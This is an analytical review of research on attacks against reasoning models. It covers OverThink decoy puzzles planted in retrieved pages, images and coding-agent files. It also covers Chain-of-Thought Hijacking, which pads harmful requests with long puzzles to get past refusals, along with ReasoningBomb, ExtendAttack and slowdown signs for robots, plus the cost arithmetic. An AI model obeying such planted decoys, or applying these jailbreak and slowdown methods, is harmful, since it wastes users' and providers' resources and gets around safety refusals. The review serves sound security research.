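The larger tests used the handwritten context-agnostic attack because searching for better versions at that scale would have cost too much. They covered 100 questions from each of two collections, SQuAD and FreshQA. SQuAD pairs simple factual questions with short Wikipedia passages, which averaged about 118 tokens. FreshQA also asks about facts, but the researchers supplied whole Wikipedia articles, which brought the average input to more than 7,000 tokens. Later revisions added MuSR, a set of short stories from which the model has to deduce who committed a murder, where a character would look for an object, or which people suit which jobs.

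The results for o1 show how much the headline figure owes to the choice of questions.

| Questions | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Added | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 162 | 7,435 | 7,273 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 565 | 7,146 | 6,581 | 13 |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |
| MuSR, assigning jobs | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |

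The amplification varies almost eightfold, while the number of added tokens hardly changes. The puzzle added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning in every test. Amplification reached 46 on SQuAD because o1 normally needs only 162 tokens to find a fact in a short passage. If it had needed 565, as it did on FreshQA, the same attack would have had an amplification of 13. The two FreshQA results also differ because of o1's normal token use, which was lower in the larger test. Amplification was 9.7 on the first five questions and 13 on the later 100, although o1 used slightly fewer tokens under attack in the larger test.

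At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, the decoy added about 44 cents to the cost of each SQuAD question and 39 cents to each FreshQA question. The planted text was about 340 tokens, so each planted token led to roughly 20 tokens of reasoning.

The attack worked less consistently on some other models. On FreshQA, o1's token counts under attack averaged 7,146 with a standard deviation of 984, which suggests that o1 solved the puzzle nearly every time. For o1-mini, the average was 3,136 and the standard deviation 3,077, as one would expect if the model often did not attempt the puzzle or stopped working on it early.

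The attack had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 on the MuSR stories. The model's reasoning grew from about 380 tokens to 710 on the murder mysteries and from 440 to 600 on the job-assignment problems, whereas on SQuAD it grew from 222 to 4,452. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 is more robust on tasks like MuSR, but they don't establish why.

Across all nine models in the latest revision, the amplification ranged from 13 to 46 times on SQuAD and from 3 to 13 times on FreshQA. The results table appears to contain at least one error, because the printed ratios for o4-mini make sense only if its clean token counts for the two datasets are swapped. The models also span several generations, but the differences between them bear on whether the problem is fading, a separate question from whether the attack works.

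### Does the answer really stay the same?

Kumar and colleagues measured answer preservation in two ways. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the known correct answer. Contextual correctness measures whether the puzzle appears in the reply. An answer scores 1 if it deals only with the user's question, 0 if it deals only with the puzzle, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

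Accuracy on factual questions changed little. On SQuAD it stayed at 100% for both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. On FreshQA it rose from 91% to 95% for o1 and fell from 89% to 87% for R1, differences small enough to be chance. Contextual correctness was 98% or higher for both models on both datasets.

The results on the murder mysteries are less favorable to the attacker, because eight of the nine models became less accurate under attack. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 80% to 66%. Every model's MuSR accuracy is an even percentage, which suggests that each task had only 50 questions, so any single model's drop is weak evidence. But eight declines out of nine would be unlikely if the attack had no effect. The average declines on the other two MuSR tasks were smaller, at one or two points. Working through a lot of unrelated arithmetic may do some harm when the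 model has to keep track of a story, but little when it only has to look up a fact.

The scoring was also lenient. The accuracy judge split each answer into claims and accepted it if any of them matched the correct answer, so an odd remark elsewhere in the reply did not count against it. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the reply about Mars ended with a stray phrase from the planted instructions. In a context-aware example on the same subject, the model's entire answer was a sentence from the planted text. It was true but vaguer than the answer to the clean page, which stated directly that there was no year to give. Most users would probably accept either reply, but someone running the application might not, especially if the same stray phrase appeared in thousands of replies.

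### Transfer and effort settings

An attacker may not want to test hundreds of variants on the target, because the queries cost money and might attract attention. Kumar and colleagues therefore took injections that their search had refined against one model and tried them on others, again with five questions.

| Refined against | Tested on o1 | Tested on o1-mini | Tested on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
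| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

Every injection transferred to some extent. The most useful result for an attacker is in the bottom row, where an injection developed on DeepSeek-R1 multiplied o1's hidden reasoning by 11.4. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, so an attacker can see in its trace exactly where a decoy fails. Hiding the trace therefore gives a closed model limited protection, at least against attackers who can practice on a similar open one. Transfer can also be poor. An injection refined against o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9, less than a third of the factor for the unrefined handwritten attack.

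The researchers also varied o1's effort setting. The attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 345 to 4,940 at low effort, from 751 to 7,313 at medium effort, and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort. The amplification ratio was highest at low effort, at 14.3, but only because the clean questions took so few tokens at that setting. The attack added about 4,600 tokens at low effort and 9,400 at high effort, so a developer who chose low effort instead of high would have halved the waste, although the ratios alone would make that choice look like a mistake.

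These results also show how both views of reasoning can be right. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview resisted many attacks better when it reasoned for longer. Raising the effort setting on its successor doubled the amount of reasoning an attacker could waste with a single planted puzzle.

### Images and coding agents

Later revisions of the study extended the attack beyond text. For images, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-5 simple questions about 15 ordinary pictures of things such as cars, fruit and animals, and about 15 pictures with distracting material added. In the published examples, GPT-5 used 704 reasoning tokens on a plain photograph of a cat and between 1,088 and 1,408 on cat pictures with added text or other distractions. For apples, the count rose from 576 to as much as 1,664.

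This is a much weaker effect, at most about three times the normal amount and around 1,100 extra tokens. It is also a different kind of attack. Some of the altered pictures were posters full of facts, a few of them in several languages, and a poster about cats is relevant when a model is asked what to know about cats. GPT-5 focused on how to care for a cat when given the plain photograph, but discussed bones, muscles and night vision when given one of the posters. This change in the answer means the attack falls short of the study's own standard for a hidden attack.

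Coding agents are a more serious target. In these programs, a model reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps, often with little supervision. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode on small Python projects, such as a blackjack game. They placed decoys in README files (which describe a project), skill files (which contain reusable instructions for agents) or the code itself. The test set had 180 samples, with 30 clean and 30 altered for each of the three file types.

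The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the results table gives 12.7. For Codex with skill files, the text gives 4.0 and the table 4.3. The tables are probably more reliable, since authors often update an abstract separately from the data. Either set of figures would mean considerable waste on a task that may already use many tokens.

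Agents can also run code, which a chatbot may be unable to do. Some of them wrote and ran a short program to solve the Markov decision process instead of doing the arithmetic in their reasoning. Such a program finishes in a fraction of a second, so a decoy that relies on tedious arithmetic should be much less effective against an agent that thinks of writing one. An attacker would then need a puzzle that is both tedious to reason about and awkward to program. However, agents are supposed to follow instructions in skill files, which makes instructions planted there harder to recognize as foreign.

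### From the laboratory to the web

The study shows that a model will often solve a planted puzzle once it has read it, but not how often an application would pass the puzzle to the model. In the question-answering tests, the researchers inserted the decoy into a Wikipedia article and gave the model that article. In the ChatGPT demonstration, they uploaded the altered document themselves. A real application may search millions of pages, split them into passages and keep only the few that best match the question, and a Sudoku grid matches very few questions. *CODE* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, makes this criticism of the prompt injection approach, arguing that it lacks an end-to-end connection between retrieval and reasoning. The context-aware version might survive this selection better because it is written around the user's topic, but it also takes the most work.

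The study also does not report anyone using the attack outside an experiment. Surveys of real web pages have found many planted instructions, but mostly of other kinds. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. The people who planted them wanted, among other things, to improve someone's reputation, protect content from AI systems or detect bots. A few recurring templates accounted for most cases. When the researchers tested real injections on 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%, and the models that complied most often were small.

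A few people have tried to waste AI systems' resources by cruder means. Google found a page in an archive of the public web designed to lure AI readers to another page, which streams text endlessly. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions to repeat a nonsense word thousands of times. This lengthens the visible answer, so it is easier to notice than OverThink. The report also describes a page with a command that would crash an agent's computer by starting endless copies of a process. If an agent ran it, the command would do far more damage than a long reasoning trace.

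These surveys can't rule out that someone has planted decoy puzzles. Google began by searching for well-known phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions, and acknowledges that it may have missed less common wording. A context-aware decoy doesn't have to contain any such phrase. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, where anyone can post text for a model to find. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections in the archive rose by 32%, though most were still unsophisticated.

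The lack of known cases may be due more to weak motives than to difficulty. An attacker can profit directly from an injection that steals data or promotes a scam, while a planted Sudoku costs the victim only cents each time a model reads it. Even an attacker who would gain from the victim's losses would need many applications to read the page.

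## The view that long harmless reasoning weakens refusal

The decoys in Kumar and colleagues' experiments made the model more expensive to run but did not change its answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, used similar puzzles to get models to answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The attack, first described in October 2025, succeeded on 94% to 100% of test requests against four leading models of that year. The researchers argue that long harmless reasoning weakens refusal, and say this directly challenges the idea that reasoning makes models more robust.

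### A puzzle before the request

In this attack, the user gives the model a long puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, followed by a harmful request and a cue to give a final answer. The model therefore does a lot of harmless reasoning before it answers the harmful part.

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. When a model picks its next token, it uses attention to give some earlier tokens more weight than others. They propose that tokens expressing harmful intent strengthen an internal signal for refusal, and harmless tokens weaken it. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token text but only 0.25% of a 20,000-token one. Attention is uneven, so the signal need not shrink in proportion, but a long enough puzzle could still push it below the level at which the model refuses. The researchers also ran a pilot study and measured the internal activity of open-weight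 models, which test this explanation more directly than the attack's success rates do.

Refusal dilution doesn't have to conflict with OpenAI's results, because the models in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments could use extra reasoning to check which instructions to follow. In refusal dilution, the extra reasoning is about something else. A model might refuse more reliably after spending 5,000 tokens on whether a request is allowed, but less reliably if it spent them on Sudoku.

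Zhao and colleagues automated the prompt writing. An attacker model writes a puzzle and fits the harmful request to it, and the target model responds. The attacker model then improves the prompt based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. This search requires neither the target's weights nor the text of its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning is again little defense.

### Success rates

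Zhao and colleagues ran their main test on only the first 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, because each attack takes a lot of computation. For comparison, they ran their own implementations of three earlier jailbreaks for reasoning models. *TRAP* (2026) summarizes Mousetrap as injecting repeated "chaos" into the chain of reasoning to mislead the model. H-CoT interferes with the model's reasoning about safety, and AutoRAN uses a weaker model to imitate the target's reasoning and refine the prompt.

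| Target | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | AutoRAN | H-CoT | Mousetrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 61% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% | 60% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 47% | 65% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 5% | 11% | 22% |

The new attack beat the best earlier one by about 30 percentage points on three of the models and by 72 on Claude 4 Sonnet, which had resisted the earlier methods well.

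The figures for the earlier attacks may understate how well they work. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, describe AutoRAN as achieving near-perfect success within a few steps, but its success rate never exceeded 69% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Different models and requests may explain some of the gap. Researchers also tend to know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so a new attack often has an advantage in the paper that introduces it.

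Zhao and colleagues also report high success rates on open-weight models. In their pilot study, which used no puzzles, s1-32B complied with 80% of harmful requests when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. On GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model, the full attack succeeded on 68% to 76% of 50 requests, depending on the effort setting. These rates are well below those in the main test but still a serious failure.

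### What repeated revision adds

The 94% rate is the share of requests for which the search found a successful prompt, not how often a single padded prompt works. Zhao and colleagues state no limit on the number of attempts.

Allowing more attempts can greatly change a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model, without any jailbreak. None counted as a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses each, a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were found at least one success for half of the requests. They also compared two jailbreaks on another small model. One led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after they changed how many responses each attack could generate and how one of the attacks searched.

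However, simple repetition is unlikely to explain the result on Claude 4 Sonnet. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), plain harmful requests to that model succeeded about 3% of the time on one try and only 5% or 6% of the time when success on any try counted.

Revising a prompt after each refusal works better than repeating it, so it is hard to tell how much the puzzle contributes to the attack's success. A control could give the same attacker model the same number of attempts and the same feedback, but forbid long puzzles. If the success rate fell from 94% to 20%, the attack's success would be mostly due to the puzzle, but if it fell only to 85%, it would be mostly due to the attacker's repeated, revised attempts. The earlier methods are a poor substitute for this control because they differ from the new attack in many other ways.

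### What the judge counts as success

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses using the rules of JailbreakBench, another public test. It was also one of the four target models, so it graded some of its own answers. Self-grading cannot explain the overall pattern, because the rates on the other three models were about as high. But all four rates depend on one judge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate or underestimate refusal, although they consider theirs stricter than those in earlier work.

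Nguyen and colleagues show how large such errors can be. One jailbreak they tested translates harmful requests into languages rare in training data. Its measured success rate was 96% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when the judge scored the content. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Gemini 2.5 Pro should catch such obvious failures, but even strong judges disagree about less obvious cases.

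Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five leading models review 6,840 responses that an earlier automated judge had flagged as successful jailbreaks. The most lenient model called 66.5% of them harmful, and the strictest called 20.0% harmful. Franco counted a response as a jailbreak only if at least four of the models agreed it was harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged responses met this standard, depending on the attack and the target.

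Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will report a false success. Suppose a judge mistakes 5% of harmless responses for jailbreaks. If an attacker makes up to 20 independent attempts at a request, stopping when the judge approves one, and every response is harmless, the chance of a false success is 64%. A search that keeps whatever the judge approves will therefore collect false successes along with real jailbreaks.

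Zhao and colleagues' published example of an attack on GPT-5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attack has succeeded. The attacker model recast the original request as an ordinary workplace scene and built it into the puzzle. Much of GPT-5's reply is routine material about company confidentiality. A judge could reasonably find the reply relevant to the original request and call the attack a success, but someone who wanted real help with that request would get little from the reply. Zaremba and colleagues had the same difficulty when their automated attacker removed the signs of bad intent from its requests.

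The example also complicates the refusal dilution explanation, which depends on the prompt containing harmful text whose influence the puzzle reduces. If the attacker has disguised that text, the model may comply because it doesn't recognize the harm, however long it has been reasoning. One example isn't enough to tell how often this happened in the main test. Zhao and colleagues say they have released their prompts, outputs and judge decisions, so other researchers could check how many of the successful prompts disguised the request and grade the responses again.

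### Disclosure

Before releasing the paper, Zhao and colleagues told several developers about the attack, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models they had tested. They supplied logs, code and prompts and offered to help. All the developers acknowledged the report, and several began evaluating ways to reduce the risk. The researchers don't describe any resulting fixes. One of the five authors was at Anthropic.

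The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where senior author Fazl Barez works, used the study to call for better ways to report such flaws. Many companies run public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, but these can draw attention to a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Private channels often lack a formal process. The initiative wants companies to set up private bounties and to consider how attackers might exploit a new capability before releasing it.

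### Reproductions and newer models

A limited search of work published up to December 2026 found no faithful reproduction of the attack by an outside group and no test of it on a model released in 2026. Such tests may still exist, particularly in papers on defenses such as *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), which removes misleading reasoning from a prompt before the target model reads it.

The closest thing to a reproduction comes from Chang and colleagues, who compared Chain-of-Thought Hijacking with their own attack. On requests from AdvBench, another public collection, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded 33% of the time against DeepSeek-7B, 32% against Qwen2.5-7B and 11% against Llama-3.2-3B. Without the attack, the rates were between 1% and 4%. The attack clearly had an effect, but a much smaller one than in the original study.

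These three are small short-answer models, so the results provide little evidence about the original targets. If refusal dilution is correct, the attack should have a weaker effect on models that don't write long traces. But a weaker effect could also arise because small models may fail to follow a complicated prompt, or because the attack may have been less carefully tuned, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

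Other attacks have also succeeded through the reasoning of some of the same models, but they do not show that length is the cause. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded on every request when tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Limiting the length of the response reduced the success rate only to 90%, although the average harmfulness score fell from 96 to 60. The paper attributes the vulnerability to how the attack structures the model's reasoning.

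*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an attack that adds forged reasoning to the prompt, written to resemble the target model's own. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini, compared with at most 4% for plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks. It works by imitating the model's reasoning rather than by making the model reason at length about a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues' prompts can also contain reasoning steps, so they might succeed partly because the model mistakes those steps for its own.

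Franco's study tested automated prompt revision, without long puzzles, on models released in 2026. In the strongest attack, an attacker model tried many versions of a prompt, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Claude Fable 5.1. These rates are far below Zhao and colleagues' 94%, but the attacks, requests and standards for success all differ, so the gap does not measure progress since 2025. Adding a long puzzle to the same search on the same models would be a much better test of whether long reasoning weakens refusal.

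## Are slowdown attacks special to reasoning models, and what do they cost?

Attackers could run up a language model's computing bill before reasoning models existed. A model that writes one token at a time costs more to run the more it writes, so an attacker only has to make it write more. OverThink, which plants decoy puzzles in pages that a model reads, resembles these older attacks. The difference is that a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens where a short-answer model writes a few thousand, and the user usually can't see the extra tokens. The harm depends on what those tokens cost and who pays for them.

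### Endless output came first

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks on the speed and energy use of many kinds of AI system, including some that don't process language. For example, a self-driving car's vision system first proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then removes the duplicates. An attacker can slow it down by making it propose many false boxes, sometimes without changing what it finally detects. Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification, because the attacker increases the number of items that a computationally intensive stage has to process. In a reasoning model, the items are reasoning steps. They treat reasoning as something that multiplies the slowdown an attacker can already cause, not as the source of a new kind of attack.

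Two attacks on ordinary language models, Engorgio and Crabs, date from around the end of 2024. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and uses them as baselines. A language model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token. Engorgio searches for a prompt that makes this token less likely. The search requires the model's weights, and the prompts it produces are gibberish. AutoDoS, the method in Crabs, needs only the model's replies. It refines a long prompt step by step until the replies become very long.

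Engorgio did not transfer to the ten models Liu and colleagues tested. Its prompts drew fewer tokens on average than simple factual questions. AutoDoS worked much better, averaging 11,585 tokens, but only about a tenth of the output from reasoning models was reasoning. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it drew 32,285 tokens, more than any version of the newer ReasoningBomb attack, but only 198 of them were reasoning tokens. An attacker can therefore make a reasoning model produce a long output with little reasoning in it.

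Slowdown attacks can also make some coding agents produce more output outside their reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues planted a decoy in a skill file, the output of OpenAI's Codex rose from 2,657 tokens to 9,929, while its reasoning rose from 186 to 795. The agents had written extra files to solve the decoy, so counting only reasoning tokens would miss most of the increase.

### What reasoning adds

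The clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, a short-answer model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. Liu and colleagues gave both models the same inputs and counted all the tokens each one wrote.

| Input | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 195 | 791 |
| 2024 AIME problems | 3,738 | 18,136 |
| ReasoningBomb puzzles | 4,148 | 21,538 |

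The puzzles produced 21 times as much output as a simple question from V3 and 27 times as much from R1. The ratio was higher, at 56, for Kimi K2, another short-answer model, because it normally answers simple questions in 48 tokens. Short-answer models are therefore about as easy to slow down as reasoning models in proportion to their normal output, but the increase in tokens was larger for R1. A puzzle added about 20,700 tokens to R1's output compared with a simple question, five times the increase for V3.

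The extra output is also less visible in a reasoning model, because R1 can put most of its tokens in the trace, while V3 has to write its 4,148 tokens in the visible answer. An attacker who plants text for someone else's model to read therefore has much more to gain from attacking a reasoning model.

In the middle row of the table, R1 used 84% as many tokens on ordinary competition problems as on the specially designed puzzles, so an attacker can cause nearly as much work with past exam problems. The gap was larger on commercial models. For example, GPT-5 used 2,222 tokens on an AIME problem and 6,783 on a puzzle.

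### Four newer attacks

ReasoningBomb, from February 2026, trains a small language model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning. Learning by trial and error gets slower as the puzzles improve, because each trial takes longer. One strong puzzle kept a target model reasoning for 191 seconds. Liu and colleagues avoided the wait by training a small network to predict how long the reasoning will be from an open model's internal state just after it reads the puzzle. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Given two new puzzles, the network correctly identified the one that would take longer 71% of the time, which was good enough to guide the training.

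The best version made eight reasoning models produce an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. Puzzles from the same small model before this training already drew 13,969, so the training added 38%. The puzzles read like normal brain-teasers. A filter that combined a test for gibberish with GPT-4o's judgment flagged 0.2% of the puzzles from one version of the attack, but flagged every AutoDoS prompt.

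*Inducing Overthink* (ICML 2026) damages the problem itself. It breaks a math problem into logical parts, then uses a genetic algorithm to change them repeatedly and keep the versions that lead to long, hesitant answers. Models tend to reason at length when a problem is incomplete or contradicts itself. On MATH, a standard set of math problems, the attack made output up to 26.1 times longer. Problems evolved on a small model also worked on large commercial ones. Kumar and colleagues object that the problems are visibly mangled, so a simple consistency check would catch them. Damaging a problem can also leave it without a correct answer, which would prevent the attack from staying hidden, as OverThink tries to do.

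*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the question laborious to read by replacing some of its characters with their numerical codes, each written in a randomly chosen number base, and adding a note that explains the scheme. The letter "a" has the code 97, which is 166 in base 7. The model has to convert each code before it can start on the question. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, o3's average response grew 2.8 times as long, from 769 tokens to 2,153, while its accuracy stayed at 97.6%. The note was essential because without it, the models could often guess a word from the letters around the code and skip the arithmetic.

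ExtendAttack needs no search and no access beyond the ability to send a prompt, but anyone who looks at the text can see the codes. It's also unclear whom a correct answer would deceive in the experiments, where the encoded text was the request itself and the person typing it would already know about the attack. Preserving the answer matters more in the paper's other scenario, where the attacker encodes parts of a public document that an application will retrieve.

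*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, from July 2026, moves the attack into the physical world by placing a readable sign in a robot's view. The strongest sign made a model take 6.96 times as long to respond, and a printed sign slowed responses by a factor of up to 4.74. The best signs combined several demands, such as a scenario, a dilemma and a formatting instruction. In the paper's worked example, the model begins its reply by saying it will provide an analysis, some pseudocode and an ethical discussion. Earlier attacks also produced this kind of long visible output, so this attack may not depend on a separate reasoning stage.

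| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main reported effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | An open model to train against, and an account on the target | 19,263 reasoning tokens on average | Unusually long reasoning |
| *Inducing Overthink* | Many queries to a small model | Output up to 26.1 times longer | A flawed problem |
| ExtendAttack | One prompt | Output 2.8 times longer on o3 | Strings of codes |
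| Robot signs | Test queries, and a sign near the robot | Up to 6.96 times the delay | A strange sign |

The effects in the table are measured in different units and from different starting points, so they can't be ranked. Gu and colleagues find the same problem across the field, where some papers report ratios and others report milliseconds, energy or token counts.

### Why ReasoningBomb barely worked in OverThink's test

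Kumar and colleagues compared their own attack, OverThink, with ReasoningBomb on o1. ReasoningBomb raised average reasoning length only from about 920 tokens to 1,100. The paper reports this as a factor of 1.12, though its rounded counts imply 1.2. OverThink raised average reasoning length by a factor of 14.6.

The amplification ratio of 287 that Liu and colleagues report seems to contradict this because they define the term differently. They divide the number of tokens the model writes by the number in the prompt, so a 60-token puzzle that draws a 17,000-token response scores about 287. Simple factual questions score 36 on this measure without any attack. The definition explains the high ratio, but it doesn't explain why o1 wrote so little.

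Kumar and colleagues don't explain the result. The most likely reason is that ReasoningBomb's puzzles are designed to be the whole request, but in this comparison o1 also had a factual question to answer. A puzzle alone gives the model no reason to think that the answer depends on solving it, whereas OverThink supplies one. The quality scores fit this explanation. The score for keeping the reply on the user's question fell to 50%, so the puzzle evidently got into some of the replies without drawing much reasoning. Researchers could test this by adding OverThink's reason to solve the puzzle to a ReasoningBomb prompt and running the comparison again.

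OverThink's results were just as uneven when Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,067 tokens, not many more than for a simple question, but MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model, wrote 31,498. GPT-5 wrote 11,301, more than it did for any version of ReasoningBomb. How well a slowdown attack works depends heavily on the target and on how the researchers deliver it, so neither baseline comparison shows that one attack is better in general.

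### A worked bill

Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink on GPT-5 with FreshQA questions, where the model reads a whole encyclopedia article. The attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 560 to 3,610. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the extra 3,050 tokens would cost an application 3.05 cents per query, or $30,500 per million queries.

The application also pays for the article. GPT-5's list price at launch was $1.25 per million input tokens.

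| | Clean page | Cost (cents) | Altered page | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 7,500 | 0.94 | 7,880 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning tokens | 560 | 0.56 | 3,610 | 3.61 |
| Answer tokens | 40 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.54 | | 4.64 |

The reasoning grows 6.4 times, but the bill only triples, because the article accounts for most of the normal cost. A given amplification therefore raises the bill by a smaller proportion when an application reads longer documents. With the short passages in SQuAD, the same calculation gives a bill about 16 times larger than normal, although the attack adds slightly less money per query.

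The $30,500 figure also holds only if the application reads an altered page for all one million queries. If only one query in a thousand involves an altered page, the attack adds about $31 to a bill of roughly $15,400, too little for a developer to notice. The attack becomes expensive when the attacker controls something the application reads for nearly every query, such as the documentation of a popular software library or a file in a company's own repository.

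### Are newer models more exposed?

Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable to OverThink. On FreshQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. Among OpenAI's models, the total rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5. (The paper calls this a 1.3-fold increase, but it is 1.7-fold.)

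These totals under attack include the reasoning a model would have done anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 340 tokens on clean pages, so its amplification was 5. If Fable 5 normally uses about 780 tokens on the same questions, its amplification is also 5, and the attack is proportionally no more effective. The attack probably did add more tokens to Fable 5's reasoning than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Otherwise, Fable 5 would have to use more than 2,500 tokens on a clean page, and none of the nine models in the main test used much more than 1,000.

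For OpenAI's models, the trend depends on where the comparison starts.

| Model (FreshQA) | Clean | Attacked | Added | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 565 | 7,146 | 6,581 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 | 1,620 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 3,050 | 6.4 |

The attack added twice as many tokens to GPT-5's reasoning as to o3-mini's, but o3-mini is a small model. It added less than half as many to GPT-5's reasoning as to that of o1, an older full-size model. GPT-5 was also less affected than o3-mini on SQuAD, where it used 2,940 tokens under attack and o3-mini used 4,900.

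An independent test by Zhu and colleagues found an even larger difference between models. On the HumanEval exercises, OverThink made o3-mini's responses 11 times longer, but those of o3, a larger and newer model, only 1.2 times longer. They think o3 recognized the decoy as irrelevant, although a more convincing decoy might still work. The attack often derailed two smaller open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, instead. On a harder set of programming tasks, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 63% to 15%, a drop any user would notice.

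The price comparison has a more basic problem, which is that it sets Fable 5's output price against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's input price. Kumar and colleagues write that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much per token, $50 per million against $3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output price was $15. The attack wastes output tokens, whose price rose by a factor of 3.3. (Their comparison of o3-mini and GPT-5 correctly uses output prices for both.) At output prices, the reasoning for one attacked query costs 2.6 cents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19.5 cents on Fable 5, or 7.6 times as much. Using the input price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make it 38 times.

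On OpenAI's models, by contrast, the attack's added cost fell from about 39 cents per FreshQA query on o1 to 3 cents on GPT-5, mainly because output tokens now cost a sixth as much. The extra cost a developer faces therefore depends at least as much on which model it buys as on when the model came out.

### Who pays

An OverThink attack mainly costs the company behind the application money, but people who run coding agents on their own accounts pay for the wasted tokens themselves.

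ReasoningBomb targets the provider. The attacker buys a flat-rate subscription, which limits the number of messages more tightly than the number of tokens, and sends puzzles. An attacker would need many accounts to do serious damage. At GPT-5's list price, a puzzle costs about 6.8 cents, so someone paying $20 a month would have to send nearly 300 a month before their use exceeded the fee. Plenty of honest customers use that much, and the provider's own costs are presumably below list price.

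Slowdown attacks can also delay other customers' requests, because requests often share a queue, memory and the guard models that screen them. Liu and colleagues simulated a server receiving both simple factual questions and ReasoningBomb puzzles. The puzzles made up 10% of requests, but with responses capped at 32,000 tokens, they took 64% of the computing time and halved the number of legitimate requests served per minute. A cap of 4,000 tokens reduced the puzzles' share of computing time to 27%.

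The 64% follows from simple arithmetic. If a fraction p of requests are malicious and each takes k times as long as an honest one, the attacker's share of the computing time is

share = pk / (1 − p + pk).

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, the attack takes 1.6/2.5, or 64%, of the computing time. The value of k depends on what honest users ask. Across the study's ten models, a puzzle took about 16 times as many tokens as a simple factual question, but only 1.6 times as many as an AIME problem. If all the honest users were working on competition math, the same attack would take about 15% of the computing time. The simulated server handled one request at a time, while real services process many together, so the effect on a commercial provider could be quite different.

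Slowdown attacks can make a robot react too late. Suppose a model that normally decides in 0.2 seconds takes 4.74 times as long because of a printed sign. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometers per hour would travel another 10 meters before the model decided. That could be fatal if the vehicle relies on the model to brake, and harmless if a separate system handles emergencies. Gu and colleagues argue that the damage from slowdown attacks in general depends not just on the amplification, but also on how much spare time or capacity the system has, whether a limit cuts the work short, whether delays pile up, and what happens when an answer is late.

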